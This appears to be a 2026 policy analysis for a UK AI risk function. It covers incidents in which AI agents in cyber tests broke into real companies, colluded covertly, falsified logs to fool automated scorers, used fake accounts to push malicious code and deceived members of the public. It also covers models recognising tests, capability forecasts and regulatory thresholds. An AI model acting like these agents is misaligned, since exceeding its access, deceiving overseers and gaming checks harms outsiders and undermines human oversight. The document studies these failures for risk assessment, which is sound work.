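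The OpenAI case shows signs of this. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group. Agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale tests of these methods in about 7% of the records it examined. But whenever METR saw an agent give its reasons, the aim was to trick the automatic scorer, not people. People regained control soon after they noticed a problem, so none of the incidents meets the narrow definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

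Early on 12 July, a large share of OpenAI's agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR could not find out why, and nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone if the agents had kept running.

A third possibility is that the incidents were near misses that revealed a propensity in some models to harm outsiders to finish a hard task when given a way out. If so, the behaviour should reappear when researchers recreate the conditions, at rates that depend on the model. It did in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

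It is much less certain whether this propensity extends beyond cyber tests, in which the agent's job is to attack something. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. "Near miss" fits the case of the open-source project, where the maintainer rejected the code, but it is too mild a term for the cases in which agents entered companies' systems.

The first and third explanations are compatible, since weak containment gave the agents an opportunity and the models' propensities determined what they did with it. The evidence for an early loss of control is weaker. A government that treated the incidents only as a containment problem would probably prevent these particular failures from recurring, but the same models could still do harm if containment failed elsewhere.

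Newer models behaved better in simulations, but they may not be safer. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the models' behaviour improved, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either their training had improved, or they were better at recognising a test. If they were recognising tests, their lower rates of misbehaviour are little evidence of how they would treat a real company.

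### What can a risk function learn from incidents?

Researchers can test only the situations they think of. Anthropic's pre-release checks found no sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. CAIRF could likewise use incidents to check which scenarios in its register assume conditions that an agent has already escaped.

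The incidents also exposed links between agents that testers had treated as separate. OpenAI's 1,200 agents were supposed to be independent trials. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. A risk assessment that multiplies one agent's chance of success by the number of agents would not account for what they can do together.

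The incidents also showed things about people and defences that no test of a model would have revealed. OpenAI's security staff lacked a warning that their colleagues already had. A maintainer's suspicion stopped the malicious code in AISI's incident, and the public library's own security system removed Mythos 5's software.

### What can't it infer?

The disclosed cases don't show how often agents misbehave. In AISI's test, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. In Anthropic's first review, the figure was six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. These rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the agents were, because Anthropic's total covers runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, including many in which it had no reason to attack a real target.

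The incident rate depends heavily on the total used to calculate it. After its first review missed the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to cyber security. It found only the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs, or about one run per 69 million records.

OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it had started. Even with that number, officials could not treat the 700 attackers as independent evidence, because the agents influenced each other. The incident is closer to a single case for estimating how often such an attack begins.

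Nobody knows how many incidents remain undisclosed. CSIS reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident, but other developers may not have searched their records, or may have found incidents and not disclosed them. Narayan's statement did not identify any reporting requirements, although the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked three days earlier which ones applied. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry-wide pattern. AISI's disclosure, five days after Anthropic's, made a pattern more likely, but all three organisations were running the same kind of test.

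The developers are unlikely to have staged the incidents to show off their products, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected this. AISI has no product to sell. Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part in it, and OpenAI then paused some of its training at considerable cost.

### Why does an incident at AISI matter?

Developers could withdraw AISI's early access to their models if they thought its tests were unsafe. The incident, in which an agent run by a British public body tried to deceive members of the public, also showed that the government's own work can cause autonomous harm. CAIRF should therefore treat AI testing as a source of risk as well as information.

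AISI had some reason to expect trouble. In April, an agent in one of its sealed environments identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, AISI published its findings on cheating in cyber tests, and a week later an alarm went off at the institute. AISI has acknowledged that it accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

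AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, and promised changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen, and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. It is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour. Martin praised its pledge not to run another such test without live monitoring and a way to switch the agent off. On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the work still to do.

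Cutting off internet access makes tests safer but may make them less informative. AISI had allowed access because a real attacker would have it, and a model in a sealed simulation may detect that the situation isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 had described its situation that way while attacking real people.

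## How soon could serious autonomous harm emerge?

AI agents caused some autonomous harm in 2026, when they broke into real companies' systems during tests. Official assessments give no date for anything much worse, such as an agent that disables services across a country or one that nobody can stop. But the assessments have become less reassuring since 2023, and AI has improved faster than some of its closest observers expected.

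### How official judgements have moved

In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted more than 50 experts about where AI was heading. AI agents could do little at the time, and one, AutoGPT, often got stuck in a loop. The office concluded in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from a future system. Many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, because the system would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being shut down.

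The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described broad agreement that known AI systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were limited. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a similar judgement from the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. The January report also warned that managing the risk could take substantial preparation, even though its timing was "unusually ambiguous".

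By December 2025, AISI had two years of its own test results. On simplified self-replication tasks, the best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world, and it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being prompted to. It wrote that many experts took the possibility of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" seriously, but told readers not to treat its findings as a forecast.

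The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published two months later, warned that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment", partly because models increasingly recognised when they were being tested.

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors sent the Prime Minister a four-page warning. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The consequences for harm were "potentially significant".

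The directors also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. They wrote that it "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

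The 2024 and 2025 reviews and the letter could all be right, because the reviews described the systems that existed at the time and the letter concerns future ones. But the basis for the judgement changed between 2024, when the experts were calm because AI was not very capable, and 2026, when the directors were concerned because nobody had reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

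Burnham quoted the directors' hedge to MPs, but also told them in his own words that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Anyone who heard only that phrase would think AISI was more certain than it was.

The closest thing to an official date is a warning from the NCSC, reported by The Straits Times, that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered cyber attack on its critical infrastructure in the next two years. That warning covers attacks by people who use AI, so it doesn't indicate when autonomous harm could emerge.

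### What became of the 2023 scenarios?

The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030, based on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how well countries cooperate. The office stressed that "scenarios are not predictions". It left out benign futures and any new government action because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult situations.

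The scenarios therefore can't be judged right or wrong, but some of their assumptions have held up better than others. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

| Scenario for 2030 | What the office imagined | Situation by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | In the late 2020s, open-source developers create agents that work together and sometimes hijack computers | Agents did this in July 2026, but they ran on a leading company's models |
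| AI disrupts the workforce | Developers focus on fairly narrow systems that many users consider technically safe | The leading models are general-purpose, and their developers have disclosed serious safety failures |
| AI "Wild West" | AI improves moderately, and criminals misuse many different systems | AI has improved rapidly, and reports of AI-assisted cyber attacks have risen sharply |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | Near 2030, a company launches a system it calls AGI, and evaluators can't tell whether it is hiding something in tests | Evaluators already have this problem with today's models |
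| AI disappoints | Agents struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision | Agents complete some tasks that take experts many hours |

The first and fourth scenarios most resemble 2026, and parts of them happened years early. In the first, the danger came from open-source systems with few safeguards. But *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents first escaped from supposedly secure environments inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

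In December 2025 AISI reported that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model may have less than a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

The "AI disappoints" scenario could still prove partly right. In it, many businesses lack the skills and data systems to use AI well, which could happen even if the models are excellent. None of the five scenarios combines very rapid progress inside a few companies with slow adoption almost everywhere else.

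### Three ways to estimate a date

The simplest forecasting method is to extrapolate a trend, which assumes that whatever caused past growth will continue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress through 2030 could plausibly continue at recent rates, slow if developers run short of data or energy, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. A predicted obstacle may not stop progress. The 2023 UK government paper cited an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026, but models have kept improving rapidly this year.

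A second method is to ask experts, which assumes that they know something useful about the future and will report it candidly. In 2023, experts' estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Across surveys from 2011 to 2022, the date by which experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving varied between 2040 and 2068. Some of this spread arises because surveys define AGI differently and use small or unrepresentative samples.

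Estimates also depend on which experts a government asks. People at AI companies see new models before anyone else, but they benefit if investors believe that powerful AI is close. Independent researchers have less to gain, but they often have to judge from older models. A government should therefore ask both groups and publish their answers separately.

Scenarios, the third method, describe several possible futures without giving the likelihood of each. They depend on planners choosing the right uncertainties. The 2023 scenarios included agents that hijack computers, but not agents that attack outsiders from inside a developer's own test. Officials can use scenarios to find gaps in a plan, but they need one of the other methods to decide how urgent those gaps are.

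### From two-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks

Suppose that agents can complete two-hour tasks half the time, and an official wants to know when they will manage forty-hour tasks, roughly a working week. Forty hours is 20 times as long, so the task length has to double about 4.3 times (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3).

| Time per doubling | Time from two-hour to forty-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 35 months |
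| 5 months | 22 months |
| 3 months | 13 months |

The first two rates are close to AISI's estimates for cyber tasks from November 2025 and February 2026. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI's directors wrote in their letter that the strongest models since then had improved even faster. Updating the calculation from eight months to five would bring the date forward by about a year. AISI had described its eight-month figure as an upper bound, a caveat that is easy to omit when copying the number into a briefing.

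A forecast depends as much on the starting point as on the speed of progress. A model with a time horizon of four hours at a 50% success rate might have a horizon of one hour at 80%. If both horizons doubled every five months, the model would reach forty hours in about 17 months at the 50% standard and about 27 months at 80%. The ten-month difference comes entirely from how reliable the official wants the agent to be.

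The estimate also depends on whether the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, the agent reaches forty hours in about 15 months instead of 22. But the same formula produces infinitely many doublings by month 25, because 5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25. Something would have to slow the growth before then, and the calculation can't show what or when.

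The best models have already gone well beyond two hours. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), an essay published by Anthropic, cited METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Forty hours is 1.3 doublings from there, or less than seven months at the five-month rate, so the leading models would reach forty-hour software tasks by about the end of 2026. Favaro and Clark expected tasks that take a person days to come within range in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027, if the trend held.

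The doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can manage has reportedly fallen from seven months to four. The examples given were three Anthropic models, released about a year apart, which could manage tasks of four minutes, an hour and a half, and 12 hours. Task length doubled about every 2.7 months between the first two models and about every four months between the second and third. Those three models alone suggest that progress was slowing, but they are too few to establish a trend in either direction. An official should therefore ask which models were used to estimate the trend.

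### Why a date for a capability is not a date for a harm

An agent that can do a week's work causes harm only if it also tends to act harmfully and has the access to do so. Test results rarely cover all three conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that many evaluations report performance without connecting it to the risk of losing control.

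An invented example shows how much access matters. Suppose 1,000 organisations let the same model run important systems, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious incident. The chance of at least one incident somewhere is about 9.5% a year, and it reaches 50% after about seven years. If 10,000 organisations do the same with an equally capable model, the annual chance is 63%, and it reaches 50% after about eight months.

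A change in the model's tendencies would also affect how soon an incident is likely. If the developer halved the chance of an incident at each of the 10,000 organisations, the chance of at least one incident within a year would fall from 63% to 39%, and it would take about 17 months for that chance to reach 50%.

This calculation assumes that incidents are independent. But a faulty update could reach every organisation on the same day, and agents can influence each other, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. Many incidents could therefore happen at once, even after several quiet years.

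Access seems to be growing. In December 2025 AISI reported that people were increasingly trusting agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. Two months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. But the number of users is a poor guide to AI systems' opportunity to cause harm, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes gives it far less power than an engineer gives an agent that manages a hospital's network.

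Harm can also come before the extrapolated date. A model that fails at most forty-hour tasks may still succeed at one after many attempts. It may not even need to complete such a long task, because some targets are easy. The models in Anthropic's incidents got into real systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so models are already capable enough to break into a badly protected organisation.

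### How accurate have forecasters been?

The 2023 UK government paper warned that quantitative forecasts often under- or overestimate technological progress. They can also leave out regulation, public acceptance and what people might achieve by combining AI systems. The last omission looks important after July 2026, when agents that were meant to work alone organised an attack together.

The Prime Minister's Office overstated the surprise when it said in November that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Some commentators, such as Mowshowitz, had expected fast progress, though METR's own team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Being right this time doesn't prove that someone is a good forecaster, because people who always predict fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast. A slow period would better test whether they can tell when progress will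 be fast and when it will be slow.

Faster AI progress than expected is a reason to forecast capabilities sooner, but a weaker reason to forecast harm sooner. Test scores can rise without any serious incident, so a forecaster who underestimated the scores might still have overestimated the danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* uses AI models as forecasters. Every week, several frontier models separately estimate the probability of catastrophes, including ones involving AI, biological threats and cyber attacks. Each model searches the web, then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. A public dashboard shows how the forecasts change over time.

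The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. These conditional forecasts could be more useful to a government than the overall estimate. If the estimated chance of a catastrophe were 2% with slow progress and 6% with fast progress, officials would have a strong reason to find out how fast AI is improving. If it were 3% in both cases, they would learn more by studying safeguards or access.

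The institute reports that on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting, the best models are now almost as accurate as superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. But the models learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check the probabilities against many real outcomes. AIRO still costs little to run and can help officials notice change, since a sudden jump in the probabilities would give them a reason to read the models' explanations and check their sources.

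### What will set the pace?

The main dispute about timing is whether AI's growing role in AI research will shorten the time before serious autonomous harm could emerge, or whether people and institutions will slow its effects.

Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that recursive self-improvement has already begun. The main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Linch thinks this understates AI's contribution, because progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly speed up, and because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Linch concludes that AI must have made the research work far more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

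That argument also gives a reason to expect limits, because if computing power already holds researchers back, each further increase in their speed will add less to progress. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, yet METR found nothing like an eightfold acceleration in the models. Favaro and Clark say recursive self-improvement has not been achieved and is not inevitable, but they think it could come before most institutions are ready.

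Progress may also be uneven across tasks. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a blog post by invertedpassion (2026), describes a $10 billion industry that pays experts to design simulated workplaces where AI agents practise. Agents now help to build and run this training. If much of the acceleration comes from this training, models will improve fastest at tasks that somebody has paid to simulate.

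Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more suspicious of the evidence. He points out that Anthropic commissioned and redacted METR's assessment, and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is a serious conflict of interest, but METR has criticised Anthropic's own risk assessments before. The directors of AISI, which has no shares to sell, also saw evidence of acceleration, although they may have relied partly on METR's work.

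Other researchers doubt that AI's effects will arrive as fast as its abilities. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace of those effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI's capabilities improve. The 2023 UK government paper gives some reasons to expect delay. Businesses' use of AI depends on their skills, readiness and the cost, and adoption had probably already slowed in some sectors because it is hard to interpret and predict what models do.

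Slow adoption would delay some autonomous harm. A hospital that takes three years to approve an agent can't suffer from that agent's mistakes in the meantime, but an agent running elsewhere could still attack it, as happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents did not depend on adoption by the wider economy, because they were already running on a developer's computers. Institutions that are slow to adopt agents may also be slow to defend themselves, so the same hospital might take three years to fix its backups.

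The two sides are therefore partly predicting different kinds of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits harm that depends on wide adoption, such as staff gradually losing the ability to work without AI. Linch's concern applies most directly inside AI companies, which adopt new models first and give them some of the most valuable access. A monitor looking for acute harm should watch those companies more closely than average use across the economy.

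Future evidence could weaken either view. The case for a sharp acceleration would be much weaker if models returned to their earlier rate of improvement even as AI took over more of the research. It would also be weaker if models kept failing at open-ended research judgement. The case for slow effects would be weaker if hospitals, banks and power companies gave new agents wide access within months of release, or if agents caused serious damage to organisations that had never adopted them. Repeating METR's assessment at several companies, with fewer redactions, would help to settle whether a sharp acceleration is likely. Counting the agents with access to critical systems would help to settle whether the effects will be slow.

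### Why use a range of dates?

A single best guess can hide an early date that is unlikely but still important for planning. Suppose an official thinks there is a 25% chance that serious harm will become possible within 18 months and a 50% chance that it will within four years. The official's best guess might reasonably be four years.

Suppose that hospitals need 18 months to install better backups. They have a 75% chance of finishing in time if they start immediately. If they wait two years because the best guess seems far off, they will finish after three and a half years, when there is about a 45% chance that the harm has already become possible, assuming that the probability rises steadily between 18 months and four years. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever preparation takes a long time.

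A range also shows disagreement among experts that an average would hide, especially if officials record each expert's view and the evidence that would change it.

Giving a separate time range for each level of harm helps planners, because a single range from next year to never would be accurate but of little use to them. Another break-in at a company could happen at any time, because agents have already done it. An outage across many hospitals depends heavily on how much access agents get and how well the hospitals can recover, and officials can investigate both now. The timing of an irreversible loss of control is the hardest to predict, so its range should be the widest.

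Each range also needs a review date, because a range calculated from AISI's eight-month doubling time would have been out of date within three months.

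## When should a warning lead to action?

A government that acts early on a warning about AI may burden a useful technology to prevent a harm that was never going to happen, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities can increase sharply from one model to the next, so good evidence of a danger may appear only shortly before the danger does.

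Governments have often waited until an accident harmed the public before setting safety limits, as Behrens and Özcan point out about several high-risk industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The United States, for example, introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Waiting was harmful, but a dam failure floods one valley, and engineers can apply the lessons to other dams. After an irreversible loss of control over AI, nobody could apply the lessons in that way.

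How much evidence a government needs before acting should depend on how much harm the action could do and whether officials can undo it. Asking a developer for its test results does little harm if the warning turns out to be false. Banning a type of model could do a great deal, and the people who would have benefited from it may never know what they missed.

### How does an indicator become a trigger?

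An indicator, such as the length of task an agent can complete, obliges nobody to do anything. To turn it into a trigger, a government has to settle four things before the result comes in:

- the threshold, meaning the level of the indicator at which something must happen
- the person who decides
- the action that person must take or consider
- the deadline.

Suppose AISI repeats its self-replication tests on every new frontier model. The government could announce that if a model keeps copies of itself running in more than half of its attempts, the minister for AI must decide within 14 days whether to ask cloud companies for stricter identity checks, and must publish the reasons either way. The details are invented, but anyone could check whether the minister had kept such a promise. CAIRF could record a similar trigger beside each entry in its register.

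Governments should set the threshold before they see a test result, because people reinterpret an awkward result once they know what they stand to lose. A developer with a release date will point out flaws in the test, and a minister responsible for economic growth may be inclined to agree. Some of those objections will be correct, but the government should hear them when it sets the threshold.

The minister must also have the power to take the action. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Without those powers, the British government could not enforce a trigger that ordered a developer to stop a release.

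A warning need not trigger action automatically. An automatic trigger works quickly, but a faulty test could then switch off software that hospitals depend on. The law can instead require a minister to decide by a deadline, which leaves room for judgement without letting the minister leave the warning unanswered.

At least 12 AI companies had frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Each framework describes the tests and safeguards a company intends to introduce as its models become more capable. But the company usually chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Behrens and Özcan describe AI risk management as a loosely defined condition, "possibly followed by" a loosely defined action, without mandatory and continuous outside oversight. In nuclear power, food,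 medicines and aviation, by contrast, governments commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that they meet it.

### Should a threshold measure capability or risk?

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as completing a 12-hour cyber task half the time. A risk threshold concerns the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an outage that kills more than 1,000 people.

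To apply a capability threshold, officials need a realistic test, testers who can get the model's best performance, and some assurance that the model did not deliberately underperform. They also need an argument, made in advance, that the ability being tested would make the harm possible. They do not need to know how likely the harm is. But the threshold ignores where people use the model, and the same ability might be harmless in a sealed research environment and dangerous in a power station.

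A risk threshold measures what the public cares about. It also takes safeguards into account, so a company could respond to a warning by strengthening them instead of withholding the model. But to estimate the risk, officials would have to know what the model can do, what it tends to do, what access it has and how often the safeguards fail. As the invented hospital example showed, modest errors in these inputs can make the range of estimates so wide that it includes almost any limit a government might choose.

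Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no test can determine. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to make that decision and be accountable to Parliament for it.

Nuclear regulators use risk thresholds. According to Behrens and Özcan, American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. France often sets stricter limits. Britain's regulator relies less on numbers and requires operators to show that they have reduced the risk as far as is feasible, and that the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the safety gained.

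Engineers can estimate such small probabilities partly because they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. AI agents have no comparable record, and the next model may behave differently from the last. The insurance exercise in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* covers only the cost of a disaster, so it would not fill that gap.

A risk limit also has to specify what it applies to, because a limit that sounds strict for each user could be very lax for a country. A 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year means about one damaged core a century among 100 reactors. Applied to each of 10,000 organisations running AI agents, the same limit would allow about one accident a year.

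Food regulators combine the two kinds of threshold. The American regulator limits pesticide residue in food. Scientists consider the health risk when they set the limits, so an inspector can measure the residue on an apple without estimating how many people it would make ill. Ministers could similarly decide how much risk from AI to accept, and AISI could translate that into test results that should trigger action. The translation would be much rougher than for pesticides, and AISI would have to revise it whenever safeguards changed or agents gained more access.

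### How far below the danger level should a threshold be?

Suppose officials review the evidence once a year and conclude that AI agents would become dangerous once they could complete forty-hour tasks. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every five months, it grows about 5.3-fold between reviews (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). A model could cross the threshold the day after one review, and officials would not find out until the next.

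They would then need time to act. If it took another year to write regulations and install safeguards, two years would have passed since the model crossed the threshold, and task length would have grown about 28-fold (2^(24/5) ≈ 28). The threshold therefore has to be 28 times lower than the danger level, at about 1.4 hours. The general rule is:

highest safe threshold = danger level ÷ 2^((review interval + time to act) ÷ doubling time)

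The table applies this rule to a danger level of forty hours.

| Doubling time | Time between reviews | Time to act | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 hours |
| 5 months | 12 months | 12 months | 1.4 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | 12 months | 38 minutes |
| 5 months | 3 months | 12 months | 5 hours |
| 5 months | 3 months | 3 months | 17 hours |

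A threshold of 1.4 hours would look much too cautious when officials set it, because a model at that level is far from being able to do a week's work. They would be tempted to choose ten hours instead, which at this pace would leave ten months for both the review and the response.

Officials can safely set a higher threshold if they review evidence and respond faster. Reviewing the evidence every three months instead of every year raises the highest safe threshold from 1.4 hours to five. Drafting regulations and agreeing emergency arrangements in advance could raise it further by shortening the response. In the formula, cutting a month from the time between reviews has the same effect as cutting a month from the response, so officials should start with whichever costs less.

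The rule leaves no margin for error. If testers underestimate a model's task length by half, officials lose five months, the time it takes for task length to double. They lose more time if a developer uses a model internally for several months before letting AISI test it.

Nobody has shown that AI agents become dangerous once they can do a forty-hour week's work. If that were the danger level, the leading models would already have passed most of these thresholds. A government that needs a year to act should therefore start work on safeguards against such agents without waiting for a new threshold.

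### What do false alarms and missed warnings cost?

A warning system can raise false alarms, miss real dangers, or do both. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

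A better test can reduce both kinds of error. Moving the threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. Suppose that AISI carries out 100 reviews, and that a serious danger is building during four of them:

| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 | 12 |
| No alarm | 1 | 84 |

The test is right in 87 of 100 reviews, yet 12 of its 15 alarms are false. This happens whenever the danger is rare, because even a small error rate among the many safe cases produces more alarms than the few dangerous cases do. An official who sees mostly false alarms therefore can't conclude that the test is bad.

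The right threshold depends on the costs of responding to alarms and of missing dangers. Suppose that responding to an alarm costs £50 million and always prevents the harm, while a missed danger costs £2 billion. The 15 responses cost £750 million, and the one miss brings the total to £2.75 billion. If a lower threshold caught all four dangers but produced 30 false alarms, the 34 responses would cost £1.7 billion, so the government would be better off despite having more than twice as many false alarms.

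If a disaster cost only £500 million, the government should instead keep the higher threshold. The lower one would prevent one more disaster, but the 19 extra responses it requires would cost £950 million.

This calculation assumes that officials respond to every alarm. With the lower threshold, 30 of 34 alarms are false, so officials may start to ignore them. If they responded to only half, they would probably miss two of the four dangers, and the total would rise to about £4.85 billion, which is far worse than using the higher threshold and responding to every alarm.

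Governments could set a low threshold for less burdensome actions and a higher one for restrictions. The first alarm might require AISI to repeat the test and the developer to hand over its records. Only a second, higher result would lead to restrictions. False alarms would then cause little disruption, and officials would have less reason to tire of them.

### Why do people ignore correct warnings?

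Intelligence agencies have long had this problem. In a 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had received many signs of what Japan was planning. But the signs were mixed with far more information that pointed elsewhere, and they stood out only after the attack.

Signs of danger from AI are ambiguous too. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the Prime Minister telling MPs that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attackers may be using AI more, or victims may have become better at recognising it or more willing to report it. Even if attacks have risen as fast as the reports, the rise is evidence of misuse and only weak evidence about agents acting on their own. Officials who wait for a signal with only one possible explanation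 will usually act too late.

Earlier false alarms also make a correct warning easier to dismiss. In the spring of 1973 Israel put its forces on alert because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and no attack came. When Egypt massed troops again that October, Israeli intelligence thought war unlikely until hours before it began.

Warnings about AI could lose credibility in the same way. In January 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that there might be a window of "only, say, five years" to protect humanity from superintelligence, according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record. If those years pass quietly, people may discount the next warning even if the evidence for it is better. A warning is more likely to stay credible through a quiet period if the forecaster gives a probability and says what would change their mind.

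Even a clear and credible warning can fail if nobody has to respond to it. One OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff who could have acted on them did not know about them. In Britain, Burnham responded to AISI's letter of 29 November within a day, but no rule required him to, and a less interested Prime Minister could have ignored it.

A trigger deals well with this last problem and partly with the other two. If officials agree in advance which result counts as a warning, they have less room to argue about its meaning, though they can still choose the wrong result to watch.

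### Should ministers wait until the evidence shows a gap?

British ministers say they will legislate where necessary, but otherwise prefer to use existing law. They believe regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI at the point of use, so the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the data protection regulator with AI that handles personal information. AISI supplies both with evidence. According to Hansard, a minister cited the Online Safety Act as proof that the government will act when it needs to.

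The British government has so far judged that it does not need to legislate on frontier AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months later, a Liberal Democrat peer complained that the government had published neither a draft law nor the consultation it had promised. In July 2026 a minister asked about AI legislation pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's transcript. That bill is meant to help Britain take advantage of the opportunities AI offers.

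Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the British government would seek shared international safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people can intervene when AI goes wrong, developers report incidents quickly, independent experts check developers' work, and bad actors cannot obtain dangerous models.

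The closest thing to a new safeguard is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government says it will pass. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill will bring data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent attacked a water company, the government might hear about it by the next day. The bill is not designed to make developers report near misses in their own tests.

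Critics of the ministers' approach can reasonably ask what evidence would be enough. Unless the government specifies this, it can keep using "where necessary" to postpone action. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the gaps are already clear. AISI has no guaranteed access to models before release, developers have no general duty to report incidents, and their safety claims don't have to be independently verified. The committee also notes that AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot force a company to act when they disagree about a risk.

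British ministers have a good argument against writing detailed safety rules into law. A law that relied on a particular estimate of AI's progress could be out of date within months. Firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so a British law might have little effect on how those firms train them, while an international agreement could achieve far more.

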